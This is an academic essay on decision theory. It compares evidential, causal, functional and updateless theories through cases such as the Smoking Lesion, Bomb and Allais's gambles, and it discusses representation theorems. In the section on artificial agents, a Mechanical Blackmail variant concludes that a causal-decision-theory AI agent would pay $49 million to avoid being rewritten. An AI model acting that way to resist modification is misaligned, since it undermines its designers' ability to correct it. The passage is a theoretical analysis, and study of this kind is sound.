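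The defence needs very accurate self-knowledge, because the stakes are so unequal. Suppose she can only roughly tell how strong her craving is. Among people who feel as she does, smokers might still be slightly more likely to have the lesion, and a very small difference is enough to make refraining better on EDT. The lesion might also act after she has finished deliberating, say by weakening her will, and then nothing she could notice beforehand would reveal it. Lewis granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind, but he thought we can still ask what someone without that knowledge should do. Yudkowsky and Soares's smoker is such a person, so on EDT she should refrain.

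### How the gaps compare

EDT is the most exact of the three theories. Given an agent's credences, with some credence in each option, its formula gives a verdict in every case, including Ahmed's bets. Its verdict in the Smoking Lesion is uncertain because the story usually leaves out what the agent knows about herself, and we can remove the uncertainty by adding that detail. But if we add that she knows herself poorly, EDT gives a verdict that hardly anyone accepts.

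CDT's formulations agree about Newcomb's problem, the Smoking Lesion and almost every choice that anyone makes. Even if our laws are deterministic, people rarely care whether acting differently would have required a broken law or a slightly different distant past. But the formulations disagree about some realistic cases. In Elga's example, someone who wants to speak the truth and is confident of a deterministic theory has to say whether it is true. A physicist could easily be in that position.

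FDT's gap affects Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, a case much more central to the theory. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some puzzles about agents with knowledge of the future are problems for theories of supposition and not for CDT. FDT's defenders might likewise argue that the lack of an account of mathematical suppositions is a problem for logicians and not for FDT. But a causal decision theorist can choose any of the main accounts of counterfactuals and still get the verdicts that motivated her theory, and she can often find out by experiment what affects what. The proposed definitions of subjunctive dependence, by contrast, give different answers about whether to take one box when the predictor is a perceptive human.

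In one respect, CDT is in a worse position than FDT. FDT may only need an account that nobody has yet found, whereas Elga's proof shows that CDT in its usual form cannot give both of the verdicts its defenders want, however exact the account of counterfactuals.

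## How much precision a criterion of rightness needs

Whether a gap in a decision theory is serious depends on whether the theory is meant to state what makes an option rational or to give agents a method for choosing. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction to defend act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Critics had complained that nobody could work out the consequences of every possible act in time to choose one. Bales answered that this would be a fault in a method for choosing, but that utilitarianism is an account of what makes right acts right, which can be true even if nobody can apply it.

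Philosophers call an account of this kind a *criterion of rightness*, and they call a method for making choices a *decision procedure*. MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess. Whoever checkmates the opponent's king wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will usually lose. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. The rule about checkmate is exact, but nobody can use it to calculate the best first move, whereas beginners find the advice about the queen very useful even though "too early" is undefined.

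So procedures need to be tractable, but criteria of rightness don't. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no realistic agent could solve their equations, but this doesn't affect whether FDT, CDT or EDT is the right criterion. A criterion can even imply that people should not use it as a procedure. MacAskill's example is someone who learns that utilitarianism is true, starts treating other people as means to an end, and does less good as a result. By utilitarian standards, it would have been better if she had never heard of the theory.

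### The argument for full precision

The complaint that FDT is inexact is different, because it concerns what the theory implies and not whether anyone can work it out. An argument that a criterion has to be fully precise might go like this:

1. In every fully described decision problem, there is a fact about which options are rational.
2. An adequate criterion of rightness determines all of these facts.
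3. A criterion that relies on an undefined notion leaves some of them undetermined.
4. So no criterion that relies on an undefined notion is adequate.

Step 3 is mistaken because a concept can have a clear application without having a definition. People knew that one billiard ball makes another move long before philosophers tried to analyse causation, and philosophers still disagree about the analysis. Several theories that rely on causation did well anyway. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone acts for a reason only if the reason causes the act. This became the standard view, even though he later admitted that he could not specify what kind of causal link it requires. For example, a climber might want to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope, and the thought might so unnerve him that he loses his grip. His wish causes the fall, but he does not let go for that reason.

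FDT's defenders make a similar comparison. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski recalls Yudkowsky's point that CDT also takes a problem's causal structure as given and leaves open how anyone learns it. The comparison is only partly fair, because FDT's gap affects more of the verdicts its defenders care about.

Step 1 is doubtful too. Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an educated person looks for only as much exactness as the subject allows, and that it would be as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. Utilitarians rely on well-being, which is a vague notion. They cannot say exactly how many years of mild contentment make up for one year of misery, or whether oysters have any well-being. Yet few people conclude that utilitarianism is not a theory. A utilitarian can reply that where well-being is vague,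 rightness is vague as well, and that a criterion that gave a sharp answer there would be wrong.

FDT's defenders could say the same about MacAskill's series of cases between a lesion and a predictor, where a tiny physical change moves the comparison between the options by $980,000. High stakes alone do not show that a vague criterion of rationality is at fault. Whether a farmer should spray a field, for example, might depend mostly on whether insects can suffer, and that could be vague as well.

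The argument would also exclude EDT, the most exact of the three theories. EDT gives a verdict once we have the agent's credences, but nobody's credences are exact to the tenth decimal place. If someone is offered a nearly even bet, there may be no fact about whether her credence is high enough to justify taking it. Anyone who accepts expected utility as a standard for human beings already accepts some imprecision.

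### What would still disqualify a criterion

A criterion is in serious trouble if it gives no verdict in the cases that were supposed to recommend it. Utilitarianism gets much of its support from easy cases, such as saving five people instead of one, so doubts about whether oysters count do it little harm. FDT agrees with CDT and EDT wherever an act correlates only with what it causes, so any reason to prefer it to them must come from cases with predictors, copies and blackmailers, and we would have no such reason if it gave no verdicts there.

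Philosophers who study vagueness often count a claim as settled if it is true however we sharpen the vague words in it. A man who is seven feet tall is tall wherever we draw the line. CDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem is settled in this sense, and so is FDT's when the predictor runs the agent's own code. FDT's verdict is not settled when the predictor is a perceptive person, because the proposed definitions of subjunctive dependence then give different verdicts. So FDT is not empty, but it is too imprecise to support the claim that it solves Newcomb's problem as most people tell it.

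It also matters how a theory's supporters fill its gaps. If they draw an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction because they want her to take one box, and leave out the arrow to the lesion because they want her to smoke, then those two verdicts are no evidence for the theory. The example of the two calculators gives Yudkowsky and Soares some independent guidance, but it stops helping roughly where the definitions begin to differ.

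### Bomb

The best-known objection to FDT comes from a case in which its verdict is fairly clear, MacAskill's Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right. The predictor makes a mistake only once in 10^24 cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. She will never meet anyone again or face another predicted choice.

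Under CDT and EDT, she should pay $100 and take Right. Under FDT, she compares the two things her function could return when she sees the bomb. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death.

- If the function returns "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left the box empty, so the agent loses nothing. With a probability of 1 in 10^24 the predictor was wrong, the bomb is there, and the agent loses D. Her expected loss is D/10^24.
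- If the function returns "Right", the bomb is almost certainly there and she pays the fee. Her expected loss is $100, give or take a negligible amount.

She should take Left unless D is more than 10^26 dollars ($100 × 10^24), about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Hardly anyone's other choices suggest that they value their life this highly. For example, someone who drives across town to save $100 runs a much greater risk of dying in a burning car.

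The verdict doesn't depend on such extreme odds either. The agent should take Left whenever the error rate is below about $100/D. If burning to death were as bad for her as losing $10 million, an error rate of 1 in 200,000 would be low enough.

Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's critique, objects in defence of FDT that the case leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, she took it, and a real agent who now sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. The real agent's response to a bomb played no part in the prediction, so under FDT she should take Right. FDT favours Left only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

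One reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) imagines an agent who always does the opposite of the prediction in the predictor's note. If the predictor always leaves a note truthfully stating what she expects the agent to do after reading it, she will always be wrong about this agent, so she cannot also have an error rate of 1 in 10^24.

A version from *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a post on the forum where FDT's supporters do much of their work, fixes both problems. There is no note, and the boxes are transparent. The predictor has predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. An agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb there, so she almost never has the chance to prove the predictor wrong. The calculation above then applies, and under FDT she should take Left.

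*Critiques of FDT* offers a different defence, that the agent does not really know she will burn. The simulated agent also sees a bomb, so an agent who sees one cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking Left leads to an empty box for the real agent. However, a commenter points out that the predictor could have studied the agent's brain without simulating her. She would then have no reason to think she might be a simulation, but FDT would still recommend Left.

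Dai adds that the defence fails for someone who cares only about what happens to her. She would reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right.

Real people would have another reason to take Right. Before looking in the box, an agent might give some small credence to there being a bomb in it for reasons unconnected with any prediction. If burning is as bad for her as losing $10 million, a credence of 1 in 100,000 makes Right at least as good as Left under FDT. Nobody in an actual room could be confident enough of the story for Left to be sensible. This protects followers of FDT from burning to death, but it does not answer the objection, which concerns someone who has the credences that the case describes.

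### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks Bomb shows that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and what each option would give her should choose the option that gives her the most. She doesn't need to calculate expected utility, because there is nothing to average over. Someone might object that a careful agent is never completely certain of anything outside mathematics. MacAskill replies that she can be certain of her evidence, and that FDT would also violate a similar principle for near-certainty.

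The principle also implies that an agent should take both boxes when both are transparent and full, and that Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay the driver once he reaches town. A MIRI employee gives another example in the comments. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1, but the predictor pays only people she predicts would pay if they lost. An agent who would pay makes 50 cents per toss on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing, so the predictor never pays out and the agent makes nothing.

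These examples show that people who follow the principle can end up poorer. Causal decision theorists already accept this about Newcomb's problem, so the examples will not persuade them. The examples are a bigger problem for someone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent in Bomb should take Right, unless the hitchhiker should pay only because of the promise.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a case that involves no promise. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes a person only if he predicts that, thirty years later, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. An agent who would do it wakes up with probability 0.999 and eventually loses a leg, while an agent who would refuse wakes up with probability 0.001 and keeps both legs. So under FDT, an agent who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg, unless losing it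 is worse than losing about 99.9% of the value of being awake.

FDT's defenders cannot dismiss this case as a freak event, because an agent who would cut off her leg nearly always wakes up and has to do it. But nearly everyone who is awake is someone who would do it, so the argument that followers of FDT do better is as strong here as in the hitchhiker's case. If we still think the agent should keep her leg, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay probably comes in large part from gratitude and good faith.

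### Updateless decision theory

Demski answers the charges of vagueness and absurdity together. He describes FDT as an umbrella term for the decision theories that MIRI's researchers favoured, and says it was left loose partly by design. For a more concrete theory he points to *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009. A follower of UDT evaluates whole policies by her *prior*, the credences she had before making any observations. She then does whatever the best policy assigns to what she observes, instead of revising her credences and choosing an act by them.

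This is fully precise for some problems, but they have to be single-player games in *extensive form*. Such a game is a tree that branches wherever chance or the agent determines what happens next, with a payoff at the end of each branch. If the agent can't tell apart two points where she chooses, a policy must treat them alike. In the repaired version of Bomb with a simulated agent, both the simulated agent and the real one see a bomb in Left, so a policy must make the same choice for both. That leaves two policies for that observation, with the expected losses calculated above. Nobody has to imagine that a sum comes out differently, because the rules of the game make the two choices match.

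This exactness depends on the person drawing the tree having already decided that the two choices go together. She would still need to decide whether the choice made by a rough model of the agent belongs with them, which is the question about subjunctive dependence again. Demski says that UDT is exact for single-player games, but that these do not cover problems with several players or with agents who are uncertain about mathematics.

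Other players do cause difficulties. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The agent does foresee it, and its best reply is to write 1. An agent that was worse at predicting people might have got an even split.

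Demski thinks taking Left in Bomb is optimal because we should judge policies by the prior. On the prior, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than an agent who would take Right. He compares someone who complains about seeing the bomb to a gambler who complains about losing a bet at those odds. However, the gambler has no choices left to make, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost but can still withdraw his stake, and the two sides disagree about whether he should.

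MacAskill had already objected that the prior is a poor guide. Suppose someone's prior favours avocado sandwiches over hummus, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado does best by her prior, yet she should obviously have hummus. Demski has a good answer, which is that the policy "have whichever I turn out to prefer" does better by her prior than "have avocado whatever happens". Judging policies by the prior gives strange results only when someone else's behaviour depends on the policy, as in Bomb.

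A more serious problem is that we have to know which prior to use. Demski holds that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents get into it, and that this supplies the probabilities. Bomb does specify an error rate. But if someone wakes up in front of a bomb and two boxes, UDT gives her no verdict until we know what she believed beforehand and how far back to look. Commenters on *Reframing* consider an agent who sets aside everything she has ever learned. She could no longer assume that her values are common, or even that she lives in a large universe. CDT and EDT use only an agent's current beliefs.

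### Ranking procedures and ranking acts

MacAskill's main reply is that judging by the prior means ranking the wrong things. Yudkowsky and Soares would judge decision theories by the utility their followers achieve. He finds this standard ambiguous, because they sometimes refer to how agents do over a lifetime, sometimes to repeated trials of one problem, and sometimes to situations the agent is not in. Most often they seem to ask which theory is best for an agent to follow, which is a question about procedures. They then call an act right if the best procedure leads to it. CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so MacAskill thinks it odd to present FDT as their rival.

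Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want FDT to be both a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. They call it a normative principle for action, and they say that each of their equations can also be read as a step-by-step method that someone could program into a machine. Demski defends the combination. In his view, the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should select the best act, and a theory is defective if these don't agree. He adds that followers of CDT or EDT would often choose FDT if they could choose a procedure for later problems, whereas followers of FDT would keep it.

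*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives two reasons why this does not favour FDT. First, the best procedure depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, but we would not be glad in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake. Second, none of the three is the best procedure for a human being. MacAskill relies on rough rules of thumb, and says that working out the value of every possible act would take him years.

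His alternative is *global* expected utility theory, on which the right act, character, rule or habit is the one with the highest expected utility, and likewise for anything else we can evaluate. Global CDT uses causal expected utility throughout. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the right act, but it may still be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example if other people can tell what she is like. The rational character then sometimes produces an irrational act. In Bomb, while the predictor was studying her, it would have been good to be someone who would take Left, but the right act now is to take Right.

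However, under global CDT, which character is right depends on who is choosing and when, as a variant of Mechanical Blackmail from Soares and Fallenstein shows. A researcher can release a virus that will cost him and an artificial agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he uses a copy of the agent's original source code to predict whether it would pay. A designer who follows CDT would build an agent that refuses. Now suppose that the agent already exists, follows CDT, and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides. Because he is working from the original code, nothing the agent does now can change his prediction. If the agent expects him to predict that it would pay, turning itself into a refuser would cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. It should therefore remain a payer, and should be willing to spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

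This also complicates Demski's claim that followers of CDT would choose FDT for later problems. A follower of CDT would choose a procedure that takes account of predictions only if they are based on what she is like from now on. For most people this procedure differs little from FDT, since nobody has made a detailed model of their earlier selves.

*Reframing* accepts that FDT and CDT answer different questions and tries to reconcile them on that basis. Everyone agrees that someone who could bind herself never to pay blackmailers should do so before she is blackmailed. She could also make a more general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. She would then do what FDT recommends, including taking Left in Bomb, without having to claim that it is rational. Decision theory would be about which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" about when to make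 oneself choose irrationally.

Dai objects that this gives up too much. He hopes for an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational. The post does not present the peace terms as the final truth either, and it leaves open exactly what "good to have committed to" covers. So the vagueness is now in the content of a promise instead of in the theory of rational choice.

The fact that a procedure is good also doesn't imply that the acts it leads to are rational. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that someone can rationally carry out a plan against her present preferences. Some of them start from the value of a way of deliberating and then defend acting in accordance with it. The second step needs its own argument. For that step, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly rely on the claim that it would be strange for rationality to recommend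 anything other than what makes people better off.

### Exact standards for artificial agents

A philosopher who finds a criterion unclear in some odd case can use her judgment if the case ever comes up, but the designer of an artificial agent has to rely on a program to behave well in situations she has not imagined. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues that people who delegate decisions to such agents should be clear about what good decision-making is. Soares and Fallenstein go further and ask for a formal definition of the best decision.

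Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing a system is not enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would oscillate regularly. The program found a circuit that worked as a makeshift radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. In a simulation, the same program would have designed a real oscillator. Soares and Fallenstein think designers can trust a system outside the conditions in which they tested it only if they understand why its method leads to good decisions, and this requires knowing exactly what a good decision is.

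They want a criterion, not a procedure. One of their definitions of UDT requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that could determine whether a search for a proof would ever succeed. They think this is forgivable in a definition, since nobody is meant to run it. They also regard CDT as unfinished by this standard. A detailed physical description of a machine contains transistors but nothing labelled "the agent's action", and nobody has explained how to find the action in it. It is also unclear how a model that ignores the transistors could take into account that some choices need more computation and might overheat the machine.

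Their definition of UDT also illustrates that exactness is not enough. Suppose "high" earns 3, "medium" earns 2 and "low" earns 1, and a program always returns "low". We can prove that this program never returns "medium", so with the "if" of formal logic we can also prove that if it returns "medium", it earns 3. The definition may therefore pick out "medium" as the program's best choice, although "high" earns more. The definition avoids this mistake for a program that runs the definition itself, but a designer cannot use it to judge how well other programs choose.

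MacAskill expects the best answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be much messier than EDT, CDT or FDT, and to depend on particular facts about the world and on how much computing power the agent has. This fits most of what Soares and Fallenstein say, since they also expect real systems to run on rules of thumb. They differ about how the exact definition would help. Soares and Fallenstein think of the rules of thumb as approximations to it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect limited agents who approximate the three theories to have similar strengths and weaknesses to ideal ones. In chess, though, players found the advice about the queen by seeing what tends to win, not by approximating the rule about checkmate. An exact criterion lets designers check whether a procedure works, but they may learn little from it about what the procedure should look like.

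Soares and Fallenstein consider what to do if nobody finds a satisfactory definition in time. Designers could have the system work out which decision theory people would want if they had longer to think. But the designers would have to trust the system to make that decision well, which already requires some understanding of what good decisions are.

### Whether FDT can be both empty and absurd

Bentham's Bulldog and MacAskill both argue that FDT has no genuine content and that its recommendations are absurd. These objections cannot both be right about the same case, because if FDT gives no verdict about Bomb, for example, it does not give an absurd one.

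The charges can be made consistent by treating them as a dilemma. If FDT's defenders leave subjunctive dependence undefined, the theory gives no verdicts. If they keep the rest of the theory and define subjunctive dependence so that an agent takes one box when the predictor simulates her, the agent will also take Left in Bomb. MacAskill seems to have something like this in mind when he says that FDT in any form will violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

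The charges can also apply to different cases. Bentham's Bulldog does not call FDT empty when the predictor runs an exact simulation, and the predictor in Bomb runs a simulation that almost never fails. He can therefore say that FDT is unclear about most predictors and wrong about the most accurate ones.

The theory's indeterminacy comes from subjunctive dependence, while its verdict in Bomb comes from judging policies without taking the observed bomb into account. A theory can have either feature without the other, as the table shows. The smoker in the table does not know her own tastes well enough for the tickle defence to apply.

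| | Agent takes account of what she sees | Agent judges policies by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential probabilities | Bomb: Right. Smoking Lesion: refrain | Bomb: Left. Smoking Lesion: refrain |
| Subjunctive dependence | Bomb: Right. Smoking Lesion: smoke | Bomb: Left. Smoking Lesion: smoke |

EDT applied to policies doesn't use subjunctive dependence, yet under it the agent should still take Left. So a perfect definition of subjunctive dependence would not help FDT's defenders with Bomb. They could avoid Left by letting the agent consider the bomb she sees, but then she would also have to take both boxes when she can see that both are full, and pay the blackmailer once his letter has arrived.

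## Whether axioms can outweigh a verdict about a case

Many people are sure that the agent in Bomb should pay $100 and take Right, although FDT recommends Left. Defenders of a theory with an unpopular verdict could answer that the theory follows from general principles we already accept, so we have to accept its verdicts. The statistician Leonard Savage defended expected utility this way in 1954, against his own first reaction to a case. Such arguments rely on representation theorems.

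### What a representation theorem proves

As Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe it in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, a typical representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, they can be represented as resulting from expected utility maximisation with one probability function and one utility function. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

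Savage's agent ranks *acts*, which he treats as functions that assign an outcome to each state of the world. His proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent's bets show which events she thinks more likely. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows, rain counts as more likely for her.
2. The axioms guarantee that she can divide the states as finely as we like, as if there were always another coin to toss. By comparing rain with events such as "at least seven heads in ten tosses", we can narrow its probability down to a single number.
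3. We then find her utilities by comparing outcomes with gambles, as in the example of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.
4. By the *sure-thing principle*, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, her choice between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Each state therefore makes its own separate contribution to an act's value, and the contributions add up to the expected utility.

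The theorem lets the agent decide what the states are. In Newcomb's problem, they might be "box B is full" and "box B is empty". Two-boxing then dominates, so anyone who satisfies the axioms and wants money takes both boxes. But the states might also be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences of 0.99 and 0.01. The expected payoffs are then the same as on EDT, and one-boxing has the higher one. Savage's formula works with either set of states. Philosophers usually add that the states must be independent of the choice, but EDT and CDT disagree about what kind of independence matters.

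Richard Jeffrey removed the division into acts, states and outcomes, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem for the resulting theory in the 1960s. In this theory, the agent ranks propositions by how much she would like them to be true. The main axiom, averaging, requires that if she prefers rain to snow, she ranks "rain or snow" between them, since it is worse news than rain and better news than snow. Preferences that obey the axioms fit the formula for EDT. However, they usually fit many probability functions, and determine a single one only if the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit.

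Brad Armendt proved a theorem for CDT in 1986. His agent has preferences *on a hypothesis*. For example, she might prefer smoking to refraining on the hypothesis that she has the lesion, and also on the hypothesis that she does not. James Joyce's 1999 theorem covers both EDT and CDT. His agent ranks propositions by preference and by likelihood under various suppositions. If the rankings obey his axioms, she can be represented as following the formula that EDT, CDT and FDT share.

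| | What the agent ranks | What the theorem yields |
|---|---|---|
| Savage (1954) | acts, as functions from states to outcomes | expected utility, once someone has specified the states |
| Bolker and Jeffrey (1960s) | propositions | the formula for EDT, usually with several possible sets of credences |
| Armendt (1986) | options on various hypotheses | the formula for CDT |
| Joyce (1999) | propositions under suppositions, by value and by likelihood | the shared formula, with the supposition left open |

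Both ordinary conditional probability and causal supposition satisfy Joyce's conditions, so his axioms favour neither theory. Bolker's theorem doesn't favour EDT either, although it yields EDT. A causal decision theorist can accept all of its axioms as an account of good news. She can say that a smoker would rather learn that she will refrain but should smoke anyway. The axioms constrain how propositions are ranked as good news, but the dispute is about whether to choose by that ranking.

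### Joyce's theorem and FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares say in their introduction that FDT "borrows" Joyce's representation theorem. Schwarz doubts that it can, because FDT seems to violate the first two conditions in the theorem's statement.

One condition of Joyce's theorem is that supposing an option leaves the agent with coherent credences, which Kocurek's two senses of "not" might secure. The other is that when the agent supposes an option, she becomes certain that she takes it. EDT and CDT meet this condition trivially, but FDT fails it in Mechanical Blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. When the agent supposes that her function returns "refuse" on receiving a letter, she should be 99.91% confident that no letter comes. Someone who gets no letter doesn't refuse to pay, so on this supposition her credence that she refuses is 0.0009 rather than the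 required 1.

FDT's defenders could avoid this by treating policies as the options. Supposing that her function returns "refuse", the agent is certain that her policy is to refuse if a letter arrives. Joyce's theorem might then apply to her ranking of policies. But it would apply equally to EDT or CDT when they rank policies, so it would not favour FDT. It would also leave open whether she should carry out the best policy once the letter has arrived, and people who would pay the blackmailer deny that she should.

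Schwarz also asks which of CDT's constraints on preference Yudkowsky and Soares reject. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem suggests an answer. An agent who sees both boxes full and leaves the $1,000 behind takes $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as Meacham and Weisberg treat them, she prefers the smaller sum here but the larger one when nobody has predicted her choice. No single ranking of sums of money fits both choices. We can say that her real preference is between policies, but then we are no longer deriving FDT from constraints on preferences between outcomes.

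Schwarz does not think FDT needs a representation theorem, and says the lack of one wouldn't matter much if Yudkowsky and Soares had not claimed one. This seems fair, since successfully adapting such a theorem to FDT would only give it something its rivals already have.

### From describing an agent to advising her

The argument from these theorems to any theory of rational choice also has a gap. People usually argue that our preferences ought to obey the axioms, that anyone whose preferences obey them can be represented as an expected utility maximiser, and that we therefore ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can be represented as an expected utility maximiser without being one, just as a cash machine can be represented as a hard-working bank teller.

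In their example, a man called Jones has a glass of aged whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility of his options. He pours it down the sink. If all his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, he has broken none of the axioms. But he has not maximised his own expected utility, because his utilities differ from the puritan's.

To close the gap, we would have to assume that the probabilities and utilities in the representation are the agent's real credences and desires. Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for this assumption. If it is an empirical claim, we have no evidence for it, because psychologists have never studied people whose preferences obey all the axioms. If it is a definition of "credence" and "utility", the advice to maximise expected utility becomes empty, because anyone who has credences and utilities in the defined sense already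 follows it, and it does not apply to anyone else.

David Christensen proposed replacing the assumption with the norm that an agent who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer staking a prize on B. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm does not require credences to be probabilities. Suppose we replace each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become −0.75, 0 and 8. These are not probabilities, but they keep the same order, so an agent who had them could prefer the same bets.

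Lyle Zynda accepts this and concludes that only the order is real, so both sets of numbers describe the same state of mind. On this view, nobody could be *much* more confident of one thing than another. Meacham and Weisberg think we need such differences to explain, for example, why people hardly have to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien.

Some of the axioms also seem to have little to do with rationality. Savage's agent must recognise infinitely many states, and Bolker's must be able to divide any proposition to which she gives some credence into more specific ones. The philosopher Patrick Suppes called such requirements *structure axioms*, because theorists need them to make the mathematics work. An agent who distinguishes only a few possibilities isn't irrational. But we cannot simply drop these axioms. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John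 Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of likelihoods over just five possibilities that obeys the natural rules for such rankings but fits no probability function. Joyce answers that an agent needs only preferences that *could* be extended to a complete set obeying the axioms. This is more plausible, but it is a further claim about rationality.

Savage's theorem also requires utilities that do not depend on the state. An ice cream must be worth the same to the agent on a hot day as on a cold one, unless we describe the two as different outcomes. Meacham and Weisberg note that if the usual argument worked, it would show that we ought to have such utilities, which is hard to believe.

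Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also objects that nothing in these theorems ties the constructed probabilities to the agent's degrees of belief. He starts from credences and utilities instead. Under dominance, his most basic requirement, the agent should prefer an option that is better in every state. He then adds conditions under which she should be indifferent between options. One condition that would lead to expected utility is that gaining one unit of utility in some state exactly makes up for losing one unit in an equally probable state. This makes the theory's main commitment easy to see, and a critic of expected utility can deny it directly.

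A defender could settle for a weaker conclusion, that we ought to choose *as if* we maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem then adds nothing, because this conclusion only repeats that our preferences should obey the axioms. That is slightly unfair, since people can accept several axioms one at a time without noticing what they jointly exclude, but they are right that the theorem gives the axioms no support. Whether we should give up a verdict depends on the credibility of the particular axiom that conflicts with it.

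### Allais's gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais found the most famous conflict of this sort. In May 1952, during a conference in Paris, he gave Savage some hypothetical choices over lunch. In the version in Savage's book, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random, and the prizes are as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
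| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain, and a 10% chance of a larger fortune doesn't seem to justify a 1% chance of ending up with nothing. With Gambles 3 and 4 they will probably win nothing either way, so they might as well go for the bigger prize.

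No expected utility maximiser who cares only about the money can have both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $500,000 have utility x, and $2,500,000 have utility 1.

- Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so x must be more than 10/11.
- Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10 > 0.11x, so x must be less than 10/11.

The preferences also violate the *independence axiom*, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with known probabilities. If an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, the axiom requires her to prefer a chance of p to an equal chance of q when the remaining probability goes to the same lottery r in both cases. Let p be $500,000 for certain, let q be a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000, and let each have an 11% chance in its mixture with r. If r is $500,000, the mixtures containing p and q are Gambles 1 and 2 respectively. If r is nothing, they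 are Gambles 3 and 4. So the axiom requires anyone who prefers p to take Gambles 1 and 3, and anyone who prefers q to take Gambles 2 and 4.

### How Savage changed his mind

Savage himself at first preferred Gambles 1 and 4. He later arranged the prizes by ticket, as in the table, and noticed that within each pair the choice makes no difference if the ticket is between 12 and 100. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

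This is a good example of how an axiom can improve someone's judgment, but the axiom showed Savage only that his preferences conflicted. He could have removed the conflict by switching to Gamble 2 instead. To decide which preference to change, he used his verdict about a third case, the choice with eleven tickets.

Someone who shares Allais's preferences can object to Savage's use of this third case. If they know that the ticket is one of the first eleven, Gamble 3 gives them $500,000 for certain. Before the draw, it gives them only an 11% chance of that. If certainty matters to them, they have reason to treat the two situations differently, and anyone who says it shouldn't matter is assuming the axiom.

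Another reply on Allais's behalf is that people care about more than money. Someone who draws ticket 1 with Gamble 2 wins nothing after giving up a guaranteed fortune, and she may regret this far more than winning nothing with Gamble 4. If we count that regret as part of the outcome, the $0 in Gamble 2 is no longer the same outcome as the $0 in Gamble 4, and expected utility can fit all of her preferences. This is reasonable for people who really expect to feel regret. But if we may add a new feature to an outcome whenever someone's preferences seem to break the axiom, no preference could ever break it, and so the axiom couldn't give us grounds to reject any verdict.

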